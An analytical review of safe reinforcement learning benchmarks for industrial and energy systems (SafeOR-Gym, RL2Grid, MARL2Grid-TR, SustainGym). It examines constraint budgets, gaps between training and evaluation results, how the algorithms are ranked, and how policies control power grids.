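With fixed deadlines, only TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget of 25. Its cost of 1,273 was 4% above the solver's optimum of 1,222. SAC-Lagrangian spent only 274, less than a quarter of the optimum. The only costs are electricity and purchased gas, so it evidently supplied much less gas than customers needed. The training plots support this inference, since SAC-Lagrangian had the highest rates of missed services and unmet demand.

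By reward alone, SAC-Lagrangian ties with the other version of SAC as the best of the eight algorithms. Combining reward and cost into a single score might not have changed this, because TRPO-Lagrangian scores higher only if the penalty is at least 0.09 per unit of cost. With a penalty of 0.05, SAC-Lagrangian would score −848 and TRPO-Lagrangian −1,274.

FOCOPS and P3O also spent less than the optimum. The solver found the lowest possible expense within the constraints, so any policy that spends less must have violated at least one. This check works even when a benchmark doesn't report constraint violations, but it misses some unsafe policies. DDPG-Lagrangian, for example, spent 39% more than the optimum and still violated the constraints the most.

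A cost near 20 is harder to interpret because very different policies with that cost would count as equally safe. If the weights are 1, it could mean that production differed from demand by about 0.65 tonnes a day, which customers might not notice, or that the policy tried to abandon one compressor service with three days left.

### Adding random breakdowns

Random breakdowns didn't change which three algorithms had the lowest costs or which three had costs in the thousands. Ramanujam and colleagues also found no qualitative difference in the violations during training.

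Results were less stable for algorithms with costs near the budget. CPO's cost fell from 30 to 8, which brought it within the budget, while OnCRPO's rose from just above the budget to four times it. Uncertain deadlines should make the task harder, so CPO's improvement probably reflects variation between training runs. Small differences around the budget are therefore a weak reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

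The breakdowns were also easy to avoid. They came at most two days early, so servicing each compressor three days before its usual deadline would prevent all of them. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian apparently did something like this, since their reported scores show no variation between test episodes. A compressor that failed without warning after a week would be a much harder test.

TRPO-Lagrangian's expense in this version was 1,217, slightly below the optimum for fixed deadlines. Earlier deadlines can't make the best schedule that satisfies the constraints cheaper. So if demand and prices were the same in both versions, TRPO-Lagrangian must have saved a little money through violations small enough to fit within its violation budget.

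### Producing liquid gases

In the air-separation production task, a plant makes liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon, which customers collect once a day. Electricity prices vary by the hour, so the plant can save money by producing when power is cheap and storing the liquid. An episode lasts a week, or 168 hourly steps. The safety cost is proportional to the amount that overflows the tanks and to any shortfall in the daily deliveries.

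To keep production realistic, Ramanujam and colleagues restrict the policy to weighted averages of operating points from the plant's records, so no action can set an hourly output outside the range of past operation. A series of permitted outputs can still overfill a tank, because the restriction covers only the hourly output.

The eight algorithms' constraint costs ranged from 11,748 for FOCOPS, about 470 times the budget of 25, to 28,864 for SAC-Lagrangian. Their expenses varied much less, from 7,295 for CPO to 8,329 for SAC-Lagrangian.

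Overflow was the main problem during training. Shortages appeared only in the second half, after some algorithms had learned to produce less. Several other algorithms had almost no shortages, which Ramanujam and colleagues attribute to surplus stock rather than better control.

The simulator rescales the weights to add up to one, which may contribute to the overproduction because their overall size then has no effect. Suppose the records contain two operating points, 60 and 100 tonnes an hour. Weights of 1 and 1 give 80 tonnes, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.1. The policy can't go below 60 tonnes unless it sets every weight to exactly zero, which switches the plant off. If customers take 50 tonnes an hour on average, a plant that never switches off overproduces by at least 1,680 tonnes a week. This would matter less if the records included hours of very low output.

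The algorithms also rank differently by number of violations than by cost. Late in training, CPO had about 9 overflow violations per episode and FOCOPS had 16 or 17, but CPO's cost in testing was more than twice that of FOCOPS. One large overflow can add more cost than many small ones, and CPO's costs differed considerably between training and testing.

### Limits that can tell algorithms apart

When every algorithm has zero cost, or every cost is 11,000 or more, the results don't show which algorithm is better at keeping within a limit. The production costs do contain some information, since FOCOPS's excess was less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's, but an algorithm that misses a limit by a factor of 470 has not shown that it can respect one. The inventory task still counts towards the suite's overall ranking of the algorithms. Ramanujam and colleagues also rank the algorithms separately on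 the production task and name FOCOPS the best.

As in the batch plant, whether a policy counts as "safe" also depends on the weights. If the weights in the production task were a thousand times smaller, FOCOPS's policy would have a cost of 11.7 and six of the eight policies would meet the budget, even though the overflows would be the same. Changing the weights would make no difference in the inventory task, because every cost there is zero.

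Two reference runs would show whether a limit is a useful test. A policy trained only for reward should break the limit, and the solver's plan should meet it. If the reward-only policy stays within the limit, the limit doesn't bind, so an algorithm can satisfy it without being trained to. The solver's plan would show, as with the batch plant, whether the environment itself makes the limit impossible to meet.

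Pan and colleagues did part of this in PowerZooJax when they narrowed the permitted voltage range until idle devices began to violate it. In the inventory task, the equivalent would be to lower the maximum backlog until a policy trained only for profit exceeds it, while checking that the solver can still find a plan that stays within the limit.

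## Why results in training and evaluation differ: eight algorithms on SafeOR-Gym

Some SafeOR-Gym policies had very different costs at the end of training and in the later test, although the simulated plant was the same. Such a difference, in cost or in reward, is a training–evaluation gap. Ramanujam and colleagues found a large gap in about a quarter of their trained policies. They suggest several causes but tested none of them.

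### The test protocol

The nine tasks come in eleven versions, so training eight algorithms on each version produced 88 policies. Each training epoch has a fixed number of episodes, ranging from 10 in the inventory and battery tasks to 128 in batch scheduling. The training result is the average over the last epoch. Ramanujam and colleagues then switched learning off, ran each policy for ten episodes and averaged the reward and the cost.

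In the SafeOR-Gym experiments, a policy is feasible if its cost is within the budget of 25. A feasible policy reaches "reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35% of the optimum. The gap between training and test figures is significant if they differ by more than 100 and by more than 30%.

The rule for gaps misses some differences that matter. A policy with a cost of 20 in training and 119 in the test would go from meeting the budget to exceeding it almost five times over, but the difference of 99 would not count as a gap. In batch scheduling, every tested cost was between 71 and 84, so a gap would have counted only if the training cost had been above 170. The lack of significant gaps there is therefore weak evidence that costs were similar in training and the test. The 30% condition is also loose where rewards are large. TRPO-Lagrangian's expense in the single-bus power task was 218,334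 in the test, and 300,000 in training would not have counted as a gap.

### Where the gaps appeared

"SAC-PID" in this table is SAC with a PID-adjusted weight.

| Task | Significant gap in cost | Significant gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | P3O | SAC-PID |
| Compressor maintenance, both versions | P3O, FOCOPS | None |
| Unit commitment, one bus | SAC-Lagrangian | None |
| Unit commitment, four buses | SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-PID | None |
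| Batteries | SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-PID | None |
| Blending | P3O, FOCOPS | P3O, DDPG-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian |
| Expansion planning | P3O | P3O, FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-PID |
| Air-separation production | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO, DDPG-Lagrangian | None |
| Batch scheduling, both versions | None | None |

(For air-separation production, the paper names only CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian in one sentence and all four algorithms in the next.)

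P3O had the most cost gaps, in five of the eleven versions. FOCOPS and SAC-Lagrangian had three each, and SAC-PID had two. The other four algorithms had one each, all in air-separation production.

The list doesn't show whether costs were higher in training or in testing, but the test results imply that three policies looked less safe in training than they turned out to be. P3O's test cost in the inventory task was zero, so its training cost must have been above 100. By the same reasoning, SAC-Lagrangian's training cost in the battery task must have been above 100, since its test cost was 0.03, and P3O's training cost in expansion planning must have been above 179, since its test cost was 79.

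The gaps in air-separation production were probably in the opposite direction, since CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had the fewest tank overflows late in training but higher test costs than P3O and FOCOPS. This is weaker evidence, because the number of overflows doesn't reflect their size.

Distribution shift cannot explain the gaps in the deterministic tasks, because demand, prices and equipment were the same in training and testing. By contrast, the reactor policies in PC-Gym failed on an unusually hot feed, a condition that was new to them. Only the maintenance task with random breakdowns was not deterministic, and chance is unlikely to explain the gaps there. FOCOPS had a test cost of 962, with a standard deviation of 38 between episodes. For the gap to be significant, the training cost must differ from this by at least 220, or nearly six standard deviations. The same two algorithms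 also had gaps in the version without breakdowns.

### Noise that is present only in training

During training, an algorithm has to try different actions to learn which are better. In most of these algorithms, the neural network outputs an average action and a spread, and the algorithm samples an action around that average. DDPG outputs a single action and adds noise to it. SAC's training objective rewards randomness, so its noise can remain large until the end of training.

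During evaluation, software usually removes the random noise from a policy's actions and takes the average action. SafeOR-Gym's experiments used the OmniSafe library, which does this when evaluating policies learned from recorded data. In another reinforcement learning library, the function described in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* also defaults to noise-free actions and ten episodes. The eight algorithms here learned in the simulator, so OmniSafe's code for recorded data doesn't show how they were tested. But their scores suggest that the evaluation was noise-free. Random actions would make scores differ across ten episodes, and Ramanujam and colleagues report that scores in the deterministic tasks hardly varied.

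Removing noise can raise or lower a policy's cost. Suppose a power line is rated at 300 MW and an episode lasts 24 hours. One policy loads the line to 298 MW on average and another to 301 MW. Noise in training gives the hourly flow a standard deviation of 5 MW. The table compares two cost rules, one that adds 1 for each megawatt of overload and one that adds 1.5 for each hour with any overload.

| Average flow | Cost rule | Cost with noise | Cost without noise |
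|---|---|---|---|
| 298 MW | 1 per MW of overload | 27.7 | 0 |
| 301 MW | 1 per MW of overload | 60.8 | 24 |
| 298 MW | 1.5 per hour of overload | 12.4 | 0 |
| 301 MW | 1.5 per hour of overload | 20.9 | 36 |

With a budget of 25, both policies fail in training and pass in evaluation under the first rule. Noise raises this kind of cost because flows above the rating add to it, but flows below the rating don't reduce it. The last row shows the opposite and more dangerous case. The policy's average action is slightly over the limit, so without noise it breaks the limit every hour. Noise brings about 42% of the hours below the limit, so the policy appears to meet the budget.

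SafeOR-Gym scores some safety violations by size and others at a fixed amount. A power line overload counts in proportion to its size in megawatts, while filling and emptying a blender at the same time adds a fixed amount, as does a product outside its specification.

Noise can also change what happens later in the episode. In the air-separation task, the plant switches off only if the policy's weights on past operating points are all zero, and the simulator counts negative weights as zero. In the earlier example, the plant has operating points of 60 and 100 tonnes an hour. If the policy's average weight on each is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, both weights are zero or below in 21% of hours, and the plant switches off. In the other hours it produces 80 tonnes on average, so its overall average is about 63 tonnes an hour.

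Without noise, both weights are always 0.01, so the plant produces 80 tonnes every hour. If customers take 63 tonnes an hour, stocks grow by almost 2,900 tonnes over a week of evaluation. In training, stocks stay roughly level and the tanks don't overfill, but only because random noise keeps switching the plant off.

This would fit the probable direction of the gaps in air-separation production. In blending, noise might explain why P3O's reward was 0.04 in the test but differed from that by more than 100 in training. Noise could occasionally reduce a blender's inflow to zero, in which case the simulator would not cancel the outflow and some product could be sold. Both explanations are conjectures, but they are easy to check by running each saved policy for another ten episodes with the noise left on. If the cost returns to its training level, noise caused the gap.

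### A policy that is still changing

If the gap remains with the noise on, the policy may have changed during the last epoch. The training result is an average over that epoch, while the test uses the policy saved at the end. Suppose an algorithm updates its policy after every episode, and the cost falls steadily from 240 to zero over the ten episodes of the last epoch. The training result is then 120 and the test cost is zero, which counts as a significant gap even though both measurements are correct.

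Policy updates can make training and evaluation results differ. This matters most for the replay-based methods, SAC and DDPG, which can update the policy many times within an epoch. The other algorithms collect a batch of episodes with one policy and then update it. Their training result describes the policy just before the final update, so policy updates can explain a gap only if that single update changed the cost by more than 100.

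A single update can have a large effect in tasks such as batch scheduling, where a tiny change in an action can make a plan infeasible. Ramanujam and colleagues link these sharp boundaries to unstable training and to P3O's gaps between training and evaluation results. They suggest that P3O's penalty may adapt too late or too erratically. Their training plots partly support this, since P3O's violations spiked temporarily midway through training in the maintenance and battery tasks. But P3O had mostly recovered by the end of training, when the training result was measured.

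### Swings in the Lagrangian weight

The weight in a Lagrangian method lags behind the policy, so the two can swing back and forth. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trace the lag to the usual update rule, under which the weight depends on the sum of all past differences between the cost and the budget. The weight is therefore too high when the policy first meets the budget, and it falls only while the cost is below the budget. If training stops during such a swing, the saved policy comes from an arbitrary point in the cycle.

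Sharp boundaries make the swings larger. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) calculate how far a policy's parameters must move to remove a violation. If the cost is g over budget and changes at a rate s as the parameters move, the distance is about g/s. The part of an ordinary Lagrangian update that lowers cost is proportional to λ × s. At a sharp boundary, where s is large, this part of the update is therefore large even though only a small step is needed.

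For example, suppose the cost is 10 over budget, λ is 1 and the algorithm multiplies each update by 0.1. If the slope s is 2, the policy has to move by 5 but moves by only 0.2. If the slope is 100, it has to move by only 0.1 but moves by 10. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction proportional to g/s whenever the policy is over budget, and report faster recovery and smaller swings on simulated robots.

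Zhang and colleagues address this with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget, together with a running estimate of disturbances. On OmniSafe's benchmarks, this reduced how often policies broke the constraint during training by up to 74%. Both papers therefore give good evidence that the weight affects violations during training, but neither includes a test of whether swings in the weight cause gaps between training and evaluation results.

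The SafeOR-Gym results suggest that such swings explain the gaps only partly, if at all. P3O had the most gaps even though it has no Lagrangian weight that rises and falls with the cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian, which does have one, had a gap in only a single task. SAC-PID, whose PID rule is meant to damp the swings, had two cost gaps, compared with three for ordinary SAC-Lagrangian.

### Old data in the replay memory

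Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the gaps of DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian to replayed data, which may distort these algorithms' cost estimates. A wrong estimate can produce a bad policy, but it doesn't directly produce a gap, because the training and test costs are both measured on episodes that the policy actually runs. If an algorithm estimates its policy's cost at 10 and the true cost is 150, both measurements should be around 150. Replayed data could lead to a gap indirectly, by making the policy change quickly late in training. However, DDPG-Lagrangian had only one cost gap despite using replayed data, while P3O, which uses fresh episodes, had five.

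Ramanujam and colleagues' explanation for CPO and FOCOPS fits the results least well. They write that gaps for these algorithms mainly reflect cautious updates that limit the reward, rather than failures to satisfy constraints. But FOCOPS had cost gaps in blending and in both maintenance versions, with test costs from 180 to 962. CPO's only gap was also in cost. It occurred in air-separation production, where CPO's test cost of 25,563 was the second highest of the eight algorithms.

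Of these causes, only noise and late changes to the policy can produce a gap by themselves. Sharp boundaries, an unstable weight and old data can widen the gap that either one produces. The published results can't show how much each cause contributed, because they include no test with the noise left on and no test of the policies saved just before the last one.

### Ten repeats of the same run

In a deterministic task, a policy without noise repeats the same run, so ten test episodes give no more information about safety than one. The variation that matters is between training runs. Each starts from random network weights and explores at random, so two runs with the same settings produce different policies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained each algorithm five times on Safety-Gymnasium's simulated robots. On a box-pushing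 task, a Lagrangian version of PPO had an average cost of 36.2 with a standard deviation of 5.0, about 14% of the average.

If costs in the maintenance task varied by a similar proportion, a second run could easily change which algorithms pass, since TRPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO and CPO all had costs between 19 and 30 with fixed deadlines. Costs may well vary by a different proportion for compressors than for robots, but we can't tell from SafeOR-Gym's ten repeats.

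More training runs would be feasible. The published training times for all 88 policies total about 210 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs of each would take about six weeks on one processor, or less than a week on ten.

### One budget for every task

SafeOR-Gym uses the same cost budget of 25 as Safety-Gymnasium. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) also uses this budget on Safety-Gymnasium. Over a robot episode of 1,000 steps, it allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. SafeOR-Gym's episodes are much shorter, so the same budget allows 0.15 per hour in air-separation production, 0.8 per period in batch scheduling, about 1 per hour in unit commitment and 4.2 per period in blending. The cost units also differ, from the number of overfull tanks to megawatts above a ramp limit.

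Li and colleagues tested the effect of using one limit for tasks of different difficulty. Their usual limits are 5 for three running and walking robots, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing a button. In a separate experiment, they set every limit to 20. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which trained on the true cost.

| Task | Usual limit | Reward at usual limit | Reward at 20 | Cost at 20 |
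|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 19.7 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 18.5 |

On the push and button tasks, the tighter limit reduced the reward by more than 60%. The three other algorithms also did worse, and Li and colleagues conclude that the shared limit made the methods indistinguishable. On the push task, PPO-Lagrangian and two of the others had rewards between 1.77 and 1.90. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on both tasks, although it achieved little else, so Li and colleagues' claim that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible is too strong for these results. By contrast, the running and walking robots used almost all of the extra allowance, or slightly exceeded it, and gained at most 7% in reward.

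Li and colleagues follow the usual remedy of giving harder tasks a higher limit. This makes algorithms easier to compare, but it makes the definition of "safe" depend on what algorithms can achieve. In a plant, the limit has to come from the damage a violation would do, so a tank can't be allowed to overflow more often just because it is hard to control. A benchmark could report results against two limits, one chosen to separate algorithms and one based on the hazard.

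Milosevic and colleagues argue that a budget for total violations makes sense for quantities a system uses up, such as fuel or total exposure, but often not for operating ranges that apply at every step. In their alternative, each violation lowers the probability that the run counts as continuing, so later rewards are worth less. If a violation multiplies this probability by 0.82, rewards after ten violations count for about 14% of their original value. The method gives no general guarantee on cumulative cost, and they do not offer it as a way to rule out dangerous actions.

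### How a cost of 11,461 came first

To rank the algorithms, Ramanujam and colleagues first select those that are Pareto-efficient, which means that no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower cost. They scale rewards and costs to between 0 and 1 within each task, and calculate a score:

**score = α × scaled reward − (1 − α) × scaled cost**

The number α sets the importance of reward relative to safety. SafeOR-Gym calculates the score for 101 values of α, from 0 (only safety matters) to 1 (only reward matters), and calls the algorithm with the highest score for the most values "best performing".

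In the maintenance task with fixed deadlines, this method names SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID as joint best. Both had a cost of 11,461, which is 458 times the budget, and saved money by leaving much of the demand for gas unmet. The result follows from the published rewards and costs, if the lowest value among the eight algorithms is scaled to 0 and the highest to 1:

| Algorithm | Cost | Scaled reward | Scaled cost | Values of α won |
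|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | 11,461 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 36 |
| FOCOPS | 616 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 25 |

The two SAC methods won fewer than half of the values but came first because TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS split the rest. Without FOCOPS, which failed to meet the budget, TRPO-Lagrangian would have won 59 values and the SAC methods 42. Whether the safest policy ranked first therefore depended on including FOCOPS in the comparison.

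The scaling also makes moderate violations look very small. DDPG-Lagrangian had the highest cost, 11,676, which sets the top of the scale. On that scale, FOCOPS's cost of 616 is only 0.05, although it is about 25 times the budget. The score does not account for the budget. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that scaling "may reduce large differences in constraint violations" and may sometimes favour methods with high rewards.

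The blending task came close to a similar result. By the same calculation, FOCOPS beat SAC-Lagrangian by 51 values to 50. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 33,597, while FOCOPS had a cost of 180 and earned almost nothing.

The ranking would be more useful for safety if it excluded every policy over the budget and then compared the rewards of the rest. Only TRPO-Lagrangian would remain in the maintenance task, and no algorithm would remain in blending or batch scheduling. Reporting no winner in those two tasks would describe the results more fairly than naming one.

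### TRPO-Lagrangian's overall lead

Ramanujam and colleagues name TRPO-Lagrangian the strongest algorithm overall. Of the eight task versions their summary covers, out of eleven, TRPO-Lagrangian was feasible in five, reached reasonable optimality in three and was Pareto-efficient in seven, more than any other algorithm on each count. It was also the best performer in three.

The other three versions, four-bus unit commitment, expansion planning and air-separation production, appear separately in an appendix. Including them changes part of the picture.

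| Algorithm | Met budget (of 8) | Met budget (of 11) | Best performer (of 8) | Best performer (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| P3O | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SAC-PID | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO and FOCOPS each rank first in three of the eleven versions. Two of TRPO-Lagrangian's first places came from the two versions of batch scheduling, which model nearly the same plant, and its cost there was almost three times the budget.

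TRPO-Lagrangian's lead over CPO in meeting the budget is also narrow. With a budget of 30, CPO would also meet it in the maintenance task with fixed deadlines, and each algorithm would meet it in seven versions. With a budget of 20, TRPO-Lagrangian would exceed it in the version with random breakdowns, and each would meet it in six.

The difference between algorithm families is much larger. Each of the five algorithms that learn from fresh episodes met the budget in at least four of the eleven versions. None of the three replay-based algorithms met it in more than two, including the inventory task, which every algorithm passed. A different budget or a second training run could easily reverse the order of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but would be much less likely to eliminate the difference between families.

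## Grid outages and changing energy demand: RL2Grid and SustainGym

Most of the gaps in SafeOR-Gym arose without any change in conditions, but real energy systems can change suddenly, as when a storm cuts a power line, or gradually, as when drivers change their charging habits over a year. RL2Grid, a benchmark for running high-voltage grids, includes sudden line failures. SustainGym, an older suite of energy tasks, includes slower changes in demand, weather and emissions.

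### Relieving an overloaded line

Grid operators use unit commitment to decide a day ahead which power stations will run, but they also have to react within minutes when a line carries more than its rating. Suppose two 100 MW power stations feed one substation, and two lines, each rated at 120 MW, run from there to a city. Electricity divides between the lines according to their electrical properties, and the shorter line takes 70% of it. That line carries 140 MW, 20 MW over its rating, and the longer one carries 60 MW.

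The operator can redispatch the generators, which means changing their planned outputs. If the two stations cut their combined output by 30 MW and a station inside the city supplies that power instead, the load on the short line falls to 119 MW. This is expensive because the city's station burns costlier fuel and the owners of the other two may need compensation.

The operator can also change the grid's topology, or how its parts connect. If the substation has two buses, the operator can put one station and one line on each. This requires only remote switching, and each line then carries 100 MW without any station changing its output.

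If the operator does nothing, the short line disconnects. All 200 MW then moves to the long line, which disconnects too, and the city loses its supply. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) note in *Managing power grids through topology actions* that one missing line can start such a cascade elsewhere in the grid. In RL2Grid, the simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two five-minute steps, so a policy has about ten minutes to act.

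### RL2Grid's tasks

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) developed *RL2Grid* with grid operators from France, Germany and Britain. The benchmark runs on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French operator RTE that is also used for the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network. Each episode covers a month of operation. The seven base cases use grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations, and all include scheduled maintenance. Four also have an "opponent", which disconnects lines at random and without warning to imitate bad weather. The policy must wait several steps before it can reconnect such a line.

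RL2Grid has 39 tasks, 32 for topology and 7 for redispatching. Topology is harder because the number of possible arrangements roughly doubles with every additional line, generator or load at a substation. By its formula, a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 arrangements, and some larger substations have more than 65,000. The tasks therefore come in difficulty levels, which range from 50 available actions to more than 73,000.

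To choose the actions for each level, the researchers ran simulations for 72 hours and ranked the actions by how long the grid survived under normal conditions. The easiest level has the 50 highest-ranked actions, which may not be the ones a policy needs after a line has failed.

No existing solver can find the best topology for a large grid, so RL2Grid has no oracle. The benchmark's main score is the survival rate, the share of the month that the grid keeps running. An episode ends early if generation can't meet demand or if part of the grid is cut off from the rest (an island). The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and operating cost.

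### What the two costs count

Each topology task also has two constrained versions, each with its own cost:

**supply cost per step = 1 if generation is below demand + 1 if any part of the grid is cut off**

**overload cost per step = overloaded lines + lines disconnected because of an overload**

The supply cost has a budget of zero, and the overload cost has a fixed positive budget. (The paper's appendix gives 50 for supply and zero for overloads, but the labels are probably swapped. A supply budget of 50 would have no effect, because the episode ends at the first violation and its total can't exceed 2.)

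With an overload budget of 50, one disconnected line uses up the budget in about four hours. Fifty lines overloaded at once for five minutes also use it up, even though that would be close to a general blackout on a real grid. The size of an overload doesn't affect the count, so a line at 101% of its rating counts the same as one at 150%.

A blackout also stops the overload count, so a policy can meet the budget by failing early. Suppose one policy runs the grid for the whole month with 60 line-steps of overload, and another causes a blackout after one day, with 20 line-steps. Only the second policy meets the budget. The supply cost would record the blackout, but that cost is part of the other version of the task.

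### Turning a momentary limit into a total

Most limits on a power grid must hold at every instant. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits describe grid safety better than a limit on a monthly total does, but they use totals because popular safe reinforcement learning algorithms are built for them. The smallest grid has 20 lines and runs for 8,064 steps a month, so a separate limit for each line at each step would mean about 161,000 constraints, each with its own weight. A total needs only one weight, and an algorithm can estimate future cost the same way it estimates future reward.

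With a budget of zero, limiting the total is equivalent in theory to setting a limit at each moment, but training is harder. The Lagrangian weight can only rise, and the supply cost gives very little information because each failed episode has a single violation, at its last step. The algorithm has to work out which of up to 8,000 earlier actions led to it.

Discounting weakens the signal further, because RL2Grid's Lagrangian formula discounts future costs like rewards, and its experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A blackout four hours ahead therefore counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, although a poor switching decision in the morning may cause trouble only at the evening peak.

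A positive budget loses more information, because the total doesn't show when the overloads happened, on which lines or how large they were. The budget also gives a controller no reason to reject any particular action while some of it is left. With a limit that applies at every moment, a controller could simulate the next five minutes and refuse any action that would overload a line.

### Survival with and without operators' rules

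Marchesini and colleagues combined the algorithms with two rules taken from operators' practice and earlier competition entries. Under the idle rule, the policy acts only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule also returns the grid to its original layout during quiet periods, one substation at a time. The table shows survival rates for PPO on the easiest topology level.

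| Grid | Random outages | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules helped PPO on every grid, even though checking them took computing time, which left fewer training steps within the 48-hour limit. They helped some other algorithms more. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised the survival rate of DQN, which learns a value for each possible action, from 0.07 to 0.86.

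Every algorithm performed poorly on the larger grids. A survival rate of 0.29 corresponds to about eight days out of a month. PPO did no better at redispatching, with survival rates from 0.08 to 0.25.

We can learn little from these scores about how policies respond to outages. On the 118-substation grids, PPO with either rule survived longer in the version with random outages than in the one without. The two versions also differ in their batteries and loads, so the outages did not necessarily help, but the policies were clearly failing for other reasons. A better test would run the same policy through the same month with and without the outages, ideally on a grid that the policy can otherwise keep running.

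Marchesini and colleagues tested a constrained algorithm, a Lagrangian version of PPO, only on the smallest grid. It failed to control the grid and still often exceeded its budgets. It also overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained algorithms did, which they tentatively attribute to the difficulty of learning anything useful under the constraints. The smallest grid has no random outages, so the published results include no constrained policy that had to deal with one.

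### Several controllers on one grid: MARL2Grid-TR

Real grids have several control centres, each responsible for a region. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, divided the same grids among several learning controllers, 3 on the smallest and 11 on the largest. All of them share one reward and one cost, because switching in one region can overload a line in another. The researchers then tested the trained policies on two years of data. These are the survival rates for topology control on the 14-substation grid:

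| Controller | No constraint | Supply constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three PPO controllers | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| One PPO controller | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| No action at all | 0.18 | – | – |

Three of the four constrained policies did worse than taking no action, and the fourth did about the same. Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless call the constraint results "promising", which is hard to accept for the supply constraint. An average survival rate of 0.19 means that at most 19% of episodes lasted the full month, so at least 81% ended in unmet demand or an island, either of which breaks the budget of zero. The average cost may still look small on a graph because it can't be above 2.

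The overload constraint may have been easier to meet because the grid collapsed so soon. A survival rate of 0.04 is about 27 hours, which leaves little time for overloads to add up. Dividing the cost by the number of hours survived would test this explanation.

The idle rule had the opposite effect here, and survival with it was only about 0.20. The paper's explanation is that the rule leaves the controllers fewer chances to practise switching sequences across several regions. That is plausible, but the experiment also differed from RL2Grid's in other ways, such as passing control to the policies at 90% of line capacity instead of 95% and letting them choose from about 200 actions instead of 50.

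Results were better for redispatching. On the 118-substation grid, with one-week episodes, a single PPO controller had a survival rate of 0.67 and a group of PPO controllers had 0.58, compared with 0.29 for taking no action. The researchers trained the policies only on February data, which they chose because conditions were harder, so most of the two-year test data came from other months. In topology control on the same grid, the group of PPO controllers survived for only a few steps.

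### Five energy systems that change

Yeh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SustainGym*, built changing conditions into their benchmark from the start. It has five environments:

| Environment | What the policy controls | What changes | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle charging | Charging rates at a car park's stations | Drivers' habits and grid emissions, summer 2019 to summer 2021 | Slight |
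| Data centre | Hourly cap on computing capacity | Grid emissions, May 2019 to May 2021 | Almost none |
| Building | Heating and cooling in each zone | Outdoor temperature, summer to winter | Large |
| Cogeneration plant | Three gas turbines and a steam turbine | Wind power on the grid, from none to 300 MW | Opposite to expected |
| Electricity market | Bids to charge or discharge an 80 MWh battery | Demand and emissions, summer to winter | No test published |

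The data-centre policy can delay low-priority jobs until electricity is cleaner. The cogeneration plant produces electricity and steam, and its turbines have to change their output more often when there is more wind power.

For each of the first four SustainGym environments, Yeh and colleagues trained one set of policies on the old conditions and another on the new ones, then tested both on the new conditions. This is a better design than testing one policy before and after the change, because both sets face a test of the same difficulty. In a before-and-after test, a policy may do worse simply because the new conditions are harder, as with the hotter feed in PC-Gym's reactor.

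The expected benefit of training on matching conditions was clearest in the building, where policies trained on a winter in Tucson, Arizona, controlled a small office in winter much better than those trained on a summer there. But in the cogeneration plant, when policies were tested with wind power, those trained with it did worse than those trained without it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the variable conditions were harder to learn from.

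### Vehicle charging before and after the pandemic

The vehicle-charging environment simulates two real car parks, with 54 charging stations at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and 52 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Each episode covers one day in five-minute steps. The policy observes how much energy each car still needs, when its driver expects to leave, and a forecast of emissions from the grid, and it sets the current at every station. The reward is the profit on the energy delivered, minus a charge for carbon emissions and a penalty for overloading the car park's cables and transformers.

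The researchers fitted a statistical model to the charging records from each of four periods and used it to generate artificial days. They also scored how well the model for one period fits the sessions of another. If the scores are natural logarithms, a typical Caltech session from autumn 2019 was about 3 times less probable under the summer 2019 model than under the model for its own period, and a typical session from summer 2021 was about 170 times less probable. At JPL, the figure for summer 2021 was about 34 times.

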